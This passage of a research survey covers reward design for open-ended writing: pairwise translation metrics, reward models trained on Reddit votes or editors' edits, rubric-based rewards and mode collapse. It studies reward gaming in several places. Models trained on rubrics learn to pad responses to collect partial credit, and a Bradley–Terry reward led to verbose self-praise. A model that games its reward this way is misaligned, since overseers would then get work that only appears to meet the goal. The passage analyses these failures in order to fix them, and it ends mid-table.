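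*PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that reads a source text and two translations of it together and predicts how much better one translation is than the other. Training penalizes the metric if swapping the translations doesn't reverse the sign of the score. A score close to zero means the two are about equally good, so the metric doesn't have to rank one valid translation above another. The table compares each approach with a metric trained to predict absolute ratings and built on a base model of the same size.

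| Test and size of model | Systems, absolute ratings (%) | Systems, comparisons (%) | Segments, absolute ratings (%) | Segments, comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22, ReMedy, 0.5 billion | 82.8 | 85.8 | 54.5 | 55.4 |
| WMT24, PEAR, 0.56 billion | 80.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| WMT24, PEAR, 3.5 billion | 80.4 | 81.5 | 57.6 | 58.1 |

Comparisons helped every time, but by less than one point on segments. The PEAR rows are the cleaner test because the two metrics in each row also shared their training data. One would expect small gains, since the comparisons came from the same ratings and contained no new judgments.

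Comparing every pair of translations also takes a lot of computation, since sixteen translations of a sentence make 120 pairs. *PEAR* avoids this by comparing every translation with the same fixed one. Human references and machine translations both worked well as the fixed translation, and the metric's ranking among its competitors hardly changed even when that translation came from a very weak system. A reference used this way is only a point of comparison, so an output can score above it.

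### Forum voters and professional writers

The largest public collection of comparisons for fiction comes from votes on Reddit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Each pair consists of two stories for the same prompt, and the one with clearly more votes counts as better. That story also had to be posted later, so that it couldn't have won by collecting votes for longer. This produced 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

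Their best reward models agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they prompted as a judge, reached 73%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, later measured 76% for GPT-5, a model from 2025, so the advantage of special training had shrunk.

The model learns that forum's preferences. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. In a separate statistical analysis, stories that detailed a protagonist's inner thoughts were more likely to win, while those with sustained first-person narration were less likely to. Votes also depend on an author's reputation and the time of posting. The forum's preferences may still become a wider standard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measures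 creative-writing reward models against a large model trained on Reddit votes, though it warns that agreement with that model wouldn't establish quality for human readers.

Fein and colleagues also checked their reward model with 46 crowd workers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked the workers to choose between the stories with the highest and lowest scores. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, which is not far above chance. Fein and colleagues count this as support, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Perhaps the AI stories were all much alike, or perhaps votes on human stories are a poor guide to AI ones.

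Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on professional writers' edits instead. The writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, removing clichés and needless explanation, and the model learned to score each edited paragraph above its draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the model on five sets of pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on each set for their model and for Fein and colleagues' Reddit model.

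| Pairs to compare | Whose choices | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | OpenAI's o3 | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI text | experts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Long stories, some by AI | experts | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| AI drafts and edited versions | experts | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Two human texts | experts | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| Two AI texts | crowd | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
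| Average | | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The last column shows why the average can mislead. A program that only detects AI text, not quality, came second overall because picking the human-written text is enough to do well on the first set. Outside that set, the model trained on edits beat o3 only on edited drafts, the kind of text it had trained on. It was slightly behind o3 on pairs of human texts and further behind on the other two sets. Its 74.3% average therefore overstates how well it judges unfamiliar writing.

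The reward model trained on Reddit users' choices did no better than chance on the experts' edits, and the model trained on the edits did no better than chance on the Reddit users' choices. Differences in taste may only partly explain this, because one model was trained on whole stories written by people and the other on single paragraphs written by AI.

A further experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives better evidence for learning from edits. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the model's pick, a random edited version and the original draft. Detecting AI text was little help in predicting their rankings, because AI had written all three. The model's pick had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of the random edit at 2.09 and the draft at 2.26. Writers also agreed with the model more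 often when the gap between two scores was larger. They preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

### Shortcuts

A reward model can predict people's choices from features, such as length, that merely accompany good writing. In the Reddit data, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they skipped this step, a small reward model levelled off at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

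A model that reads both texts at once can also favour one because of its position. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first of two responses the higher score about 60% of the time. Their own model at first favoured the second response, but training it on every pair in both orders brought the split close to even. Researchers also correct for position in testing. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, evaluates its models on each Reddit pair in both orders and averages the results.

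Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built two reward models from the company's own preference data, which are mostly Chinese. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on 200,000 pairs. The other was a pairwise model, which read two responses together, wrote a critique and gave each a score. It was trained on about 10,000 selected pairs of writing. On 1,036 test pairs of creative writing, the Bradley–Terry model was right 64.7% of the time and the pairwise model 57.5%.

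Jia and colleagues used each reward model to train the same language model to write, and the less accurate one, the pairwise model, led to better writing. The Bradley–Terry reward led to responses that were 45% longer, and over a fifth of the average response was explanation of how well it met the request, compared with less than a twentieth under the pairwise reward. Some responses from the model trained on the Bradley–Terry reward became unreadable, yet that model scored higher on a public writing benchmark, at 8.87 against 8.29. On the company's own test, which Jia and colleagues found to match human judgments closely, it scored lower, at 2.83 against 3.84.

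The training method changed along with the reward model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. With the pairwise model, a response earned 1 if it beat another response picked at random from the same batch and −1 if it didn't. Under that rule, rambling self-praise can't earn more than 1, however highly the reward model rates it. The advantage of pairwise training was also smaller when training began from a stronger writing model. People then preferred the result of pairwise training on 28 of 166 requests and that of Bradley–Terry training on 18, and saw no difference on 120.

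A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicts how the model will behave in training, as was the case for the subtitle reward model in *RIVAL*.

### Right choices without good reasons

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects that reward models such as LitBench's don't explain why one story is better. An obvious response is to have the model write its reasons before it chooses. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for this in *Beyond Correctness*, which tests whether reward models can judge style when there are no errors to find. They collected 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements, and screened out serious mistakes and large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts for creative quality, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

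Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, and prompted language models averaged 53.9%, both close to guessing. Of three reward models that reason first, one scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Ying and colleagues use the 81.8% to contrast reasoning models with the others, but it looks like an exception, because a larger model from the same series, with more than four times as many parameters, scored only 64% when Wang and colleagues tested it.

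There are other reasons for caution. One of the four score-only models was built for mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which suggests a copying error. Ying and colleagues stress that accuracy varies widely between genres, and one model was right on only 18.2% of Chinese poems. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that model probably got two pairs out of eleven right.

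Fein and colleagues' reward model agreed with Reddit voters on 78% of story pairs when it only named the better story, but on 72% when it had learned to write an explanation first. It was trained on explanations from GPT-4.1, so it may have learned to imitate arguments that had little to do with why readers voted as they did.

Wang and colleagues suggest why reasons may add so little. A model can pick the better of two outputs half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because it was better organized, and wrote that both were factually correct. A human critic had chosen the same answer because the other one contained historical mistakes. Across a set of general chatbot requests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with critiques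 that didn't match the human ones. Some of these critiques may still have been sound, since two readers can like the same story for different reasons.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave a reward model extra reward in training when its critique made the same main points as a person's. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the Reddit stories, by 1.0 on the crowd's choices between AI texts and by 2.0 on Ying and colleagues' pairs. The gains are small, but the human critiques came from general requests, not fiction. The critiques also recorded what the reader was looking for, which a choice alone does not. Developers can ask for this directly by having people write down what a good answer must do before anyone compares two answers.

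## Grading against written criteria

Experts who disagree about the best answer may still agree on what any good answer must do. Two editors, for example, may disagree about which of two stories is better but agree that a story shouldn't explain its own moral. Supporters of written criteria rely on this kind of agreement, which lets a grader check the shared requirements and leave everything else to the writer. Unlike a count of errors, written criteria can also require something positive, such as a vivid detail.

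Teachers call a list of grading criteria a rubric. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three levels of detail from educational testing. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric divides the grading into yes-or-no questions. Rewards for training often use yes-or-no questions because a judge can answer each one independently of the others.

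### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, usually with seven or eight criteria. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, an LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of them:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

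where *c<sub>j</sub>*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if response *y* to prompt *x* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose the prompt is "In under 300 words, write about someone returning to a house they used to live in." A rubric might read:

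| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Somebody returns to a house they used to live in | 1.0 |
| The reader can tell what has changed, in the house or in the person | 1.0 |
| The piece is under 300 words long | 1.0 |
| At least one detail makes this house unlike any other | 0.7 |
| The ending doesn't explain what the piece means | 0.9 |

One writer submits a comic monologue by a burglar who skips the creaking third stair out of habit, then realizes he is in his old home, where his bedroom is now a gym. Another describes a retired teacher who walks through empty rooms the day before a demolition and stops at a door frame where someone once pencilled her height. Both pieces get a reward of 1, though they share almost no words. In a third piece, a man finds that a house full of memories seems smaller and concludes that home is where the heart is. This piece misses the last two criteria and gets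 3.0/4.6, or 0.65.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the response a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than adding up the weights. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators likewise gave more useful scores when they judged a translation as a whole after marking its errors.

### Does training on rubrics work?

The main test used HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, with about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table used the single rating.

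| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a language model | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics clearly beat a judge with no guidance. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but its lead is only 0.3 points. The larger gain came when the model that wrote the rubrics could see a reference answer. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so models trained that way have an advantage on it. On a multiple-choice science test, rubrics also gave a relative gain of up to 7% over a judge with no rubric.

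Weighting the criteria did not raise the score in a separate comparison. The full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, and the same rubrics without the importance labels led to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A fixed list with items such as "response is concise" also did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reward to Targeted Reward*, found the same advantage for prompt-specific criteria in long informative texts, for which references rarely exist. Their reward checks a text against questions specific to its prompt, and it outperformed an LLM judge's general assessment.

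### How far physicians agree on the criteria

The case for rubrics depends on experts agreeing on whether a response meets a criterion. HealthBench tested this by having several physicians check the same response against the same criterion. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians and the model grader, GPT-4.1. The grader's macro F1 score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.709 out of 1. These results suggest that the model can replace a physician as a grader about as well as another physician could, but they don't show that its grades are correct.

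Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 of these verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one response, usually by two physicians. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases and split on 22.5%, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

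Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Accounting for medical specialty or conversation topic did not reduce that remainder. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones.

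For part of the data, a separate panel of physicians labelled each conversation by its kind of uncertainty. The odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when nothing was uncertain, but they didn't rise when the medicine itself was unsettled. Physicians who might have recommended different treatments could apparently still agree on whether a reply met a criterion, which supports the case for rubrics. The effect of missing context is small compared with the variation between cases, but it suggests that a fuller prompt would help more than a longer rubric.

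These verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations, so agreement could be higher or lower on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. The physicians agreed most on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed more on those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality with the same verdicts, so some of this pattern is inevitable. If the pattern holds, it is awkward for training, which often involves choosing between responses of similar quality.

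### How the answer key returns

Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics came from reference answers, but a rubric written this way can carry over more of the reference than its author intends. In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies three numbers to get 780 mEq, then recommends a cautious first dose of about 150 mEq. The rubric's essential criteria require a response to use that formula and to recommend about 150 mEq.

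If a second doctor recommends 100 mEq as an equally cautious start and meets every other criterion, the reward falls from 1 to 0.81 with Gunjal and colleagues' weights. If the doctor also estimates the deficit by another method, the response misses the criteria for the formula and the worked calculation too, and the reward falls to 0.49. The judge would be applying the rubric correctly in both cases. Similarly, a rubric based on the demolition story might require pencil marks on a door frame, and the burglar story would lose points for having a creaking stair instead.

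Some rubrics take very little from the expert's answer. Another of Gunjal and colleagues' references is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so the language model supplied most of them. The question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric requires responses to explain how "immulcifiers" work.

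Loosening the criteria solves this problem but lets weak outputs pass. "The piece is well written" would exclude neither the burglar story nor the teacher story, but a generous judge would also give the point to the story about the man with the house full of memories. A useful criterion must be met by every valid output and failed by many weak ones. There may be few such criteria for a story.

### Long answers and partial credit

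Even a sound rubric can reward the wrong behaviour once a model trains on it. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for 545,000 open-ended science questions, averaging 14.5 criteria each. When they trained a model with Gunjal and colleagues' weighted average, it learned to write at length and pick up points on many criteria without solving the problem. Within 100 training steps, the average response exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with about 6,300 for a model trained on questions with checkable answers. The questions differed, so the lengths aren't strictly comparable, but Chen and colleagues also saw the behaviour in individual responses.

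The rewards were also close together, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt and rescales the differences in reward, so the main harm from a narrow spread is probably that the judge's mistakes can determine which response scores higher.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SciRubric, adds one more criterion, which is that the final answer must match the reference. It has a weight of 4.0, while no other criterion has more than 1.0. The standard deviation rose to 0.238, and results on an open-ended science test improved:

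| Reward | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.3 |
| Verdict on the final answer alone | 9.8 |
| Weighted average of criteria | 18.7 |
| Criteria plus final answer (SciRubric) | 23.6 |

With Chen and colleagues' new term, a wrong response could still earn most of the reward. An average rubric has 4.3 essential criteria and about ten others, so the final answer is worth between 23% and 35% of the total. These figures don't support their claims that the term is dominant and that partial credit can't make up for a wrong answer. They mention an optional rule that would come closer to this by generally keeping wrong answers below 0.5.

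The fix also requires an answer key again. This is reasonable in science, where a question often has one right answer that people can explain in different ways. A story has no final answer to check, so its grader needs some other protection against padding.

### A reference as a yardstick

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem, with scores bunched at the top, when training agents to search the web and write reports. At first, a judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing any other report. About half of the scores came out close to 1, which made good reports hard to tell from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the judge scored generously because it had no other report for comparison.

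They next had the judge decide whether each report won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model. The agent's early reports lost nearly every time, so the scores collapsed towards 0. In the final design, the judge sees both reports and rates each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If the weighted totals are *J* for the agent's report and *J*<sub>ref</sub> for the reference, the score is

$$\frac{J}{J+J_{\text{ref}}}.$$

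A score of 0.5 means that the agent's report and the reference are equally good. Xie and colleagues then convert the scores into five levels of reward, from 0 for scores below 0.425 to 1 for scores of 0.5 or higher. If the reference earns 0.80 on the rubric, the agent's report must earn about 0.59 to get any reward and 0.80 to get the full reward.

The reference here is a standard for comparison, like the fixed translation in *PEAR*, and a report can be as good as the reference without resembling it. All reports that equal or beat the reference get the same reward. However, the judge reads the two side by side and might still favour a report that makes the same points as the reference. Xie and colleagues didn't test this. The final design also rates each criterion on a finer scale than the first design did, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the reference.

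*QUEST* also limits partial credit in a way that needs no answer key. The total reward is 0.75*s* + 0.25*sf*, where *s* is the reward from the rubric and *f* is the share of citations that support their claims. Because *f* is multiplied by *s*, perfect citations add nothing to the reward for a report that scores zero on the rubric.

### Searching for the criterion that fails

A weighted average gives a biography with nine true claims and one false one a reward of 0.9. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from a stricter rule, under which an output is correct only if it meets every criterion:

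$$r(x,y)=\min_{j}\; c_j(x,y).$$

Checking every criterion takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for a program, which may have infinitely many possible inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second model, the critic, to identify the criterion that an output is most likely to fail. An outside check, such as a comparison with Wikipedia or a run of the program, then determines whether the output fails that criterion. The critic gets the reward if it does, and otherwise the reward goes to the model that wrote the output. This removes the incentive to pad, because every extra claim gives the critic another chance to find an error.

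In eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

The critic has to keep learning as the writer adapts. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a test with a smaller model, 82.5% of the writer's claims were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic. But the writer achieved this by making fewer claims. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the writer trained with a learning critic made 21.6. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the writer adapted, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

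Wu and colleagues expect the method to work for stories, but their experiments cover only facts and code, where an outside check is available. When they replaced that check with random verdicts, the writer ended up slightly worse than before training. No source like Wikipedia exists for checking whether a character is believable. A critic rewarded for finding failures would also have an incentive to propose criteria that a good story can fail, such as having a surprise ending. Someone would have to limit it to requirements that competent readers share.

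### Combining criteria with an overall score

A piece can meet every criterion and still be dull. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore combine the rubric score *s<sub>r</sub>* with an overall score *s<sub>g</sub>*, which a judge gives without seeing the rubric. A third score, *s<sub>c</sub>*, comes from small programs that check exact requirements such as the number of words. All three run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

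$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha},$$

where α sets the influence of the overall score. If the prompt contains nothing that a program can check, *s<sub>c</sub>* drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

Weng and colleagues first tested this on RewardBench 2, where a grader has to pick out the best responses. One of its six categories, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers. The grader must score all the correct answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any correct answer over another.

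| Grader | All categories (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 91.8 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 88.6 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 85.1 | 97.3 |

The rubric alone did worse than the overall score in general but better on Ties, as one would hope from a method meant to treat different valid answers alike. That advantage depends on which model writes the rubric. When an open model wrote it instead of GPT-5, the rubric's result on Ties fell to 80.9%, while its overall result fell by only two points. Rubrics tied too closely to one correct answer would have this effect, though Weng and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

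They also used the scores to train a model with 7 billion parameters. On WritingBench, it rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall score, 57.9 with the rubric, 58.4 with both and 59.3 with the hybrid of all three. Training with an ordinary reward model based on preferences gave 58.7, only 0.6 points below the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage was much larger on a test of following exact instructions, where it reached 69.2 and the preference model reached 56.1. Written criteria seem to add most when the requirements are already explicit.

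### Feedback that shows where the fault is

All these methods reduce the judge's findings to one number. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards much of what the judge found. If a model writes a long program with one broken button, a low reward makes every part of the program less likely, including the parts that work.

They tested the idea on small web applications. Their rubrics describe what a user should be able to see or do, such as opening a panel with a click, but not how to code it, so different programs can pass. A judge examines the code, lists the requirements it fails and points to the lines that are probably responsible. If a program scores below average for its prompt, training penalizes those lines up to three times as strongly as the rest. If it scores above average, training reinforces the faulty lines at the normal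 strength and the sound ones slightly more.

| Feedback | Applications that pass (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85 |
| 1 if every criterion is met, otherwise 0 | 27.00 |
| Graded score | 33.00 |
| Graded score, always pushing against faulty lines | 37.00 |
| Graded score and located faults, as described above | 41.25 |

The model learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, presumably because so few programs met every criterion. Locating the faults helped more than grading did. The gains were uneven, and the pass rate for tools, one kind of application, fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

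A translation could benefit in the same way, since a judge can point to a wrong name or a missing clause. Feedback that points to specific places would probably miss faults that have no particular location, such as the shifting style in Kim and colleagues' mixed documents. It also considers only one output at a time, so the outputs about the burglar and the retired teacher would still get equal rewards, and a model that wrote about burglars every time would not be penalized.

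## Rewarding the range of valid outputs

If twenty people ask a model for a story about someone returning to a former home and all of them get a burglar's monologue, you can see the problem only by reading the stories together. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want to reward a model not only for the quality of each output but also for covering more of the valid set, or for serving readers with different tastes.

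### Why a fair grader doesn't protect variety

One might expect the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model to preserve whatever variety that model had. With the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability of output *y* under the starting model, π(*y*) is its probability under the trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't help, so *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives the best possible model,

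$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

If two outputs are equally likely before training, the ratio of their probabilities after training is *e*^(reward gap/β). The ornate and plain versions of a passage had a reward gap of 0.32, because readers chose the ornate one 58% of the time.

| β | Ornate version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
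| 0.3 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | about 1 in 80 trillion |

With β at 1, the model writes ornately about as often as readers choose ornate prose. With a weaker penalty, the same mild preference makes nearly all of its outputs ornate. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that this loss of variety, which researchers call mode collapse, results from the objective itself and not from a failure of training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The results are compatible because the second requires only that no output's probability fall to exactly zero. A plain version with a one in 80 trillion chance of appearing meets that requirement, even though in practice no reader will see it.

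A fair grader would give both versions the same reward. The exponential terms then cancel, so the trained model produces the two versions in the same proportions as the starting model. If the starting model wrote ornately 90% of the time, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β. Fair scores can therefore preserve existing variety but can't restore variety that earlier training removed.

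Without the penalty, training may not preserve the range of valid outputs, even if the scores are fair. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which every correct approach to a problem earns the same reward. If one approach appears in 40 of 100 attempts and another in 20, the first is rewarded twice as often, so training strengthens it more. Eventually, the approach that was most common at the start replaces all the others. The analysis treats the approaches as independent, but in a real language model, strengthening one also affects others.

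### How much variety trained models lose

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) credits Kirk and colleagues with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves models' outputs less varied than imitation training alone does. It also cites West and Potts, who found that models without this later training did better on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for repetition by having each one answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. They converted the responses to vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos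 for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better point of comparison. The original study compared them with similarities between answers to different requests, which are typically about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So there is real repetition, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

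Jiang and colleagues had also reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled responses from 43 of the original models, they found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%. The responses were more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but they still included a long tail of rarer comparisons. Neither study has a human baseline, and people might choose the river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from crowd workers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

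Comparing a model before and after training gives more direct evidence of a reward's effect. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model that scored only quality. The average number of distinct responses to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which had less variety to begin with, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

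Rewards are not the only cause of lost variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and found that the stage at which variety collapsed depended on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models lose most of their variety while they are still imitating examples, and that some are more varied than the data they should match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data, which a better reward would not remove.

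Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and other graders. Agreement dropped among responses that people had rated about equally. They take this to mean that reward models assign different scores to equally good answers, which would push training towards one of them. Part of the drop is inevitable, though, because chance accounts for more of the differences in ratings when responses hardly differ in quality. Even an excellent grader would show a weaker correlation on such responses.

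### A preference for familiar text

Human judges may themselves be a source of mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer typical text, and that reward models learn this preference from them. They write the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)+\varepsilon,$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the output's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The middle term gives a higher reward to text that is already probable under the starting model.

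The estimate of α, the strength of raters' bias toward predictable text, comes from 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The more predictable response tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model measured predictability. However, a predictable answer may also be clearer than an equally correct alternative, in which case part of the measured bias is a fair reward for clarity.

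Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The gap between the probabilities of two equally useful outputs now widens. If α and β are both 0.1, then γ is 2, so a 60% to 40% split becomes 69% to 31%. More comparisons from the same kind of judges won't correct this, because their choices are biased.

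Some of the lost variety can be recovered without training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can often describe a spread of answers they don't produce. On prompts that called for an even spread, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. *Verbalized Sampling* uses the model's ability to describe a spread by asking it for five responses together with their probabilities.

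| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five responses | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Simply asking for five jokes produced most of the gain for jokes, but the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt also helped. For instance, telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made it use the most common metaphor less often, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. A developer could automatically add such instructions to every request instead of changing the reward.

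### Rewarding a list of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, made the request for several answers part of training. The model reasons once and then lists *K* different answers, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>K</sub>*. If *Y*\* is the set of correct answers, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in Y^*],$$

or one point for every listed answer that belongs to the set. An additional reward for format discourages repeats.

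In the example with four good translations, the best strategy with a single answer key was to give translation A every time. If *Y*\* contains all four and *K* is 4, the model has to list all of them to get full marks. But if *K* is 3, the model can get full marks by listing A, B and C every time, so it can still stop producing D.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, with *K* set to 3. In the table, coverage measures how many correct diagnoses the three answers contained. The next column gives the accuracy of the first answer when the model produced a list, or of a randomly chosen answer when it answered three times separately.

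| Training | Test | Coverage | One answer correct (%) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
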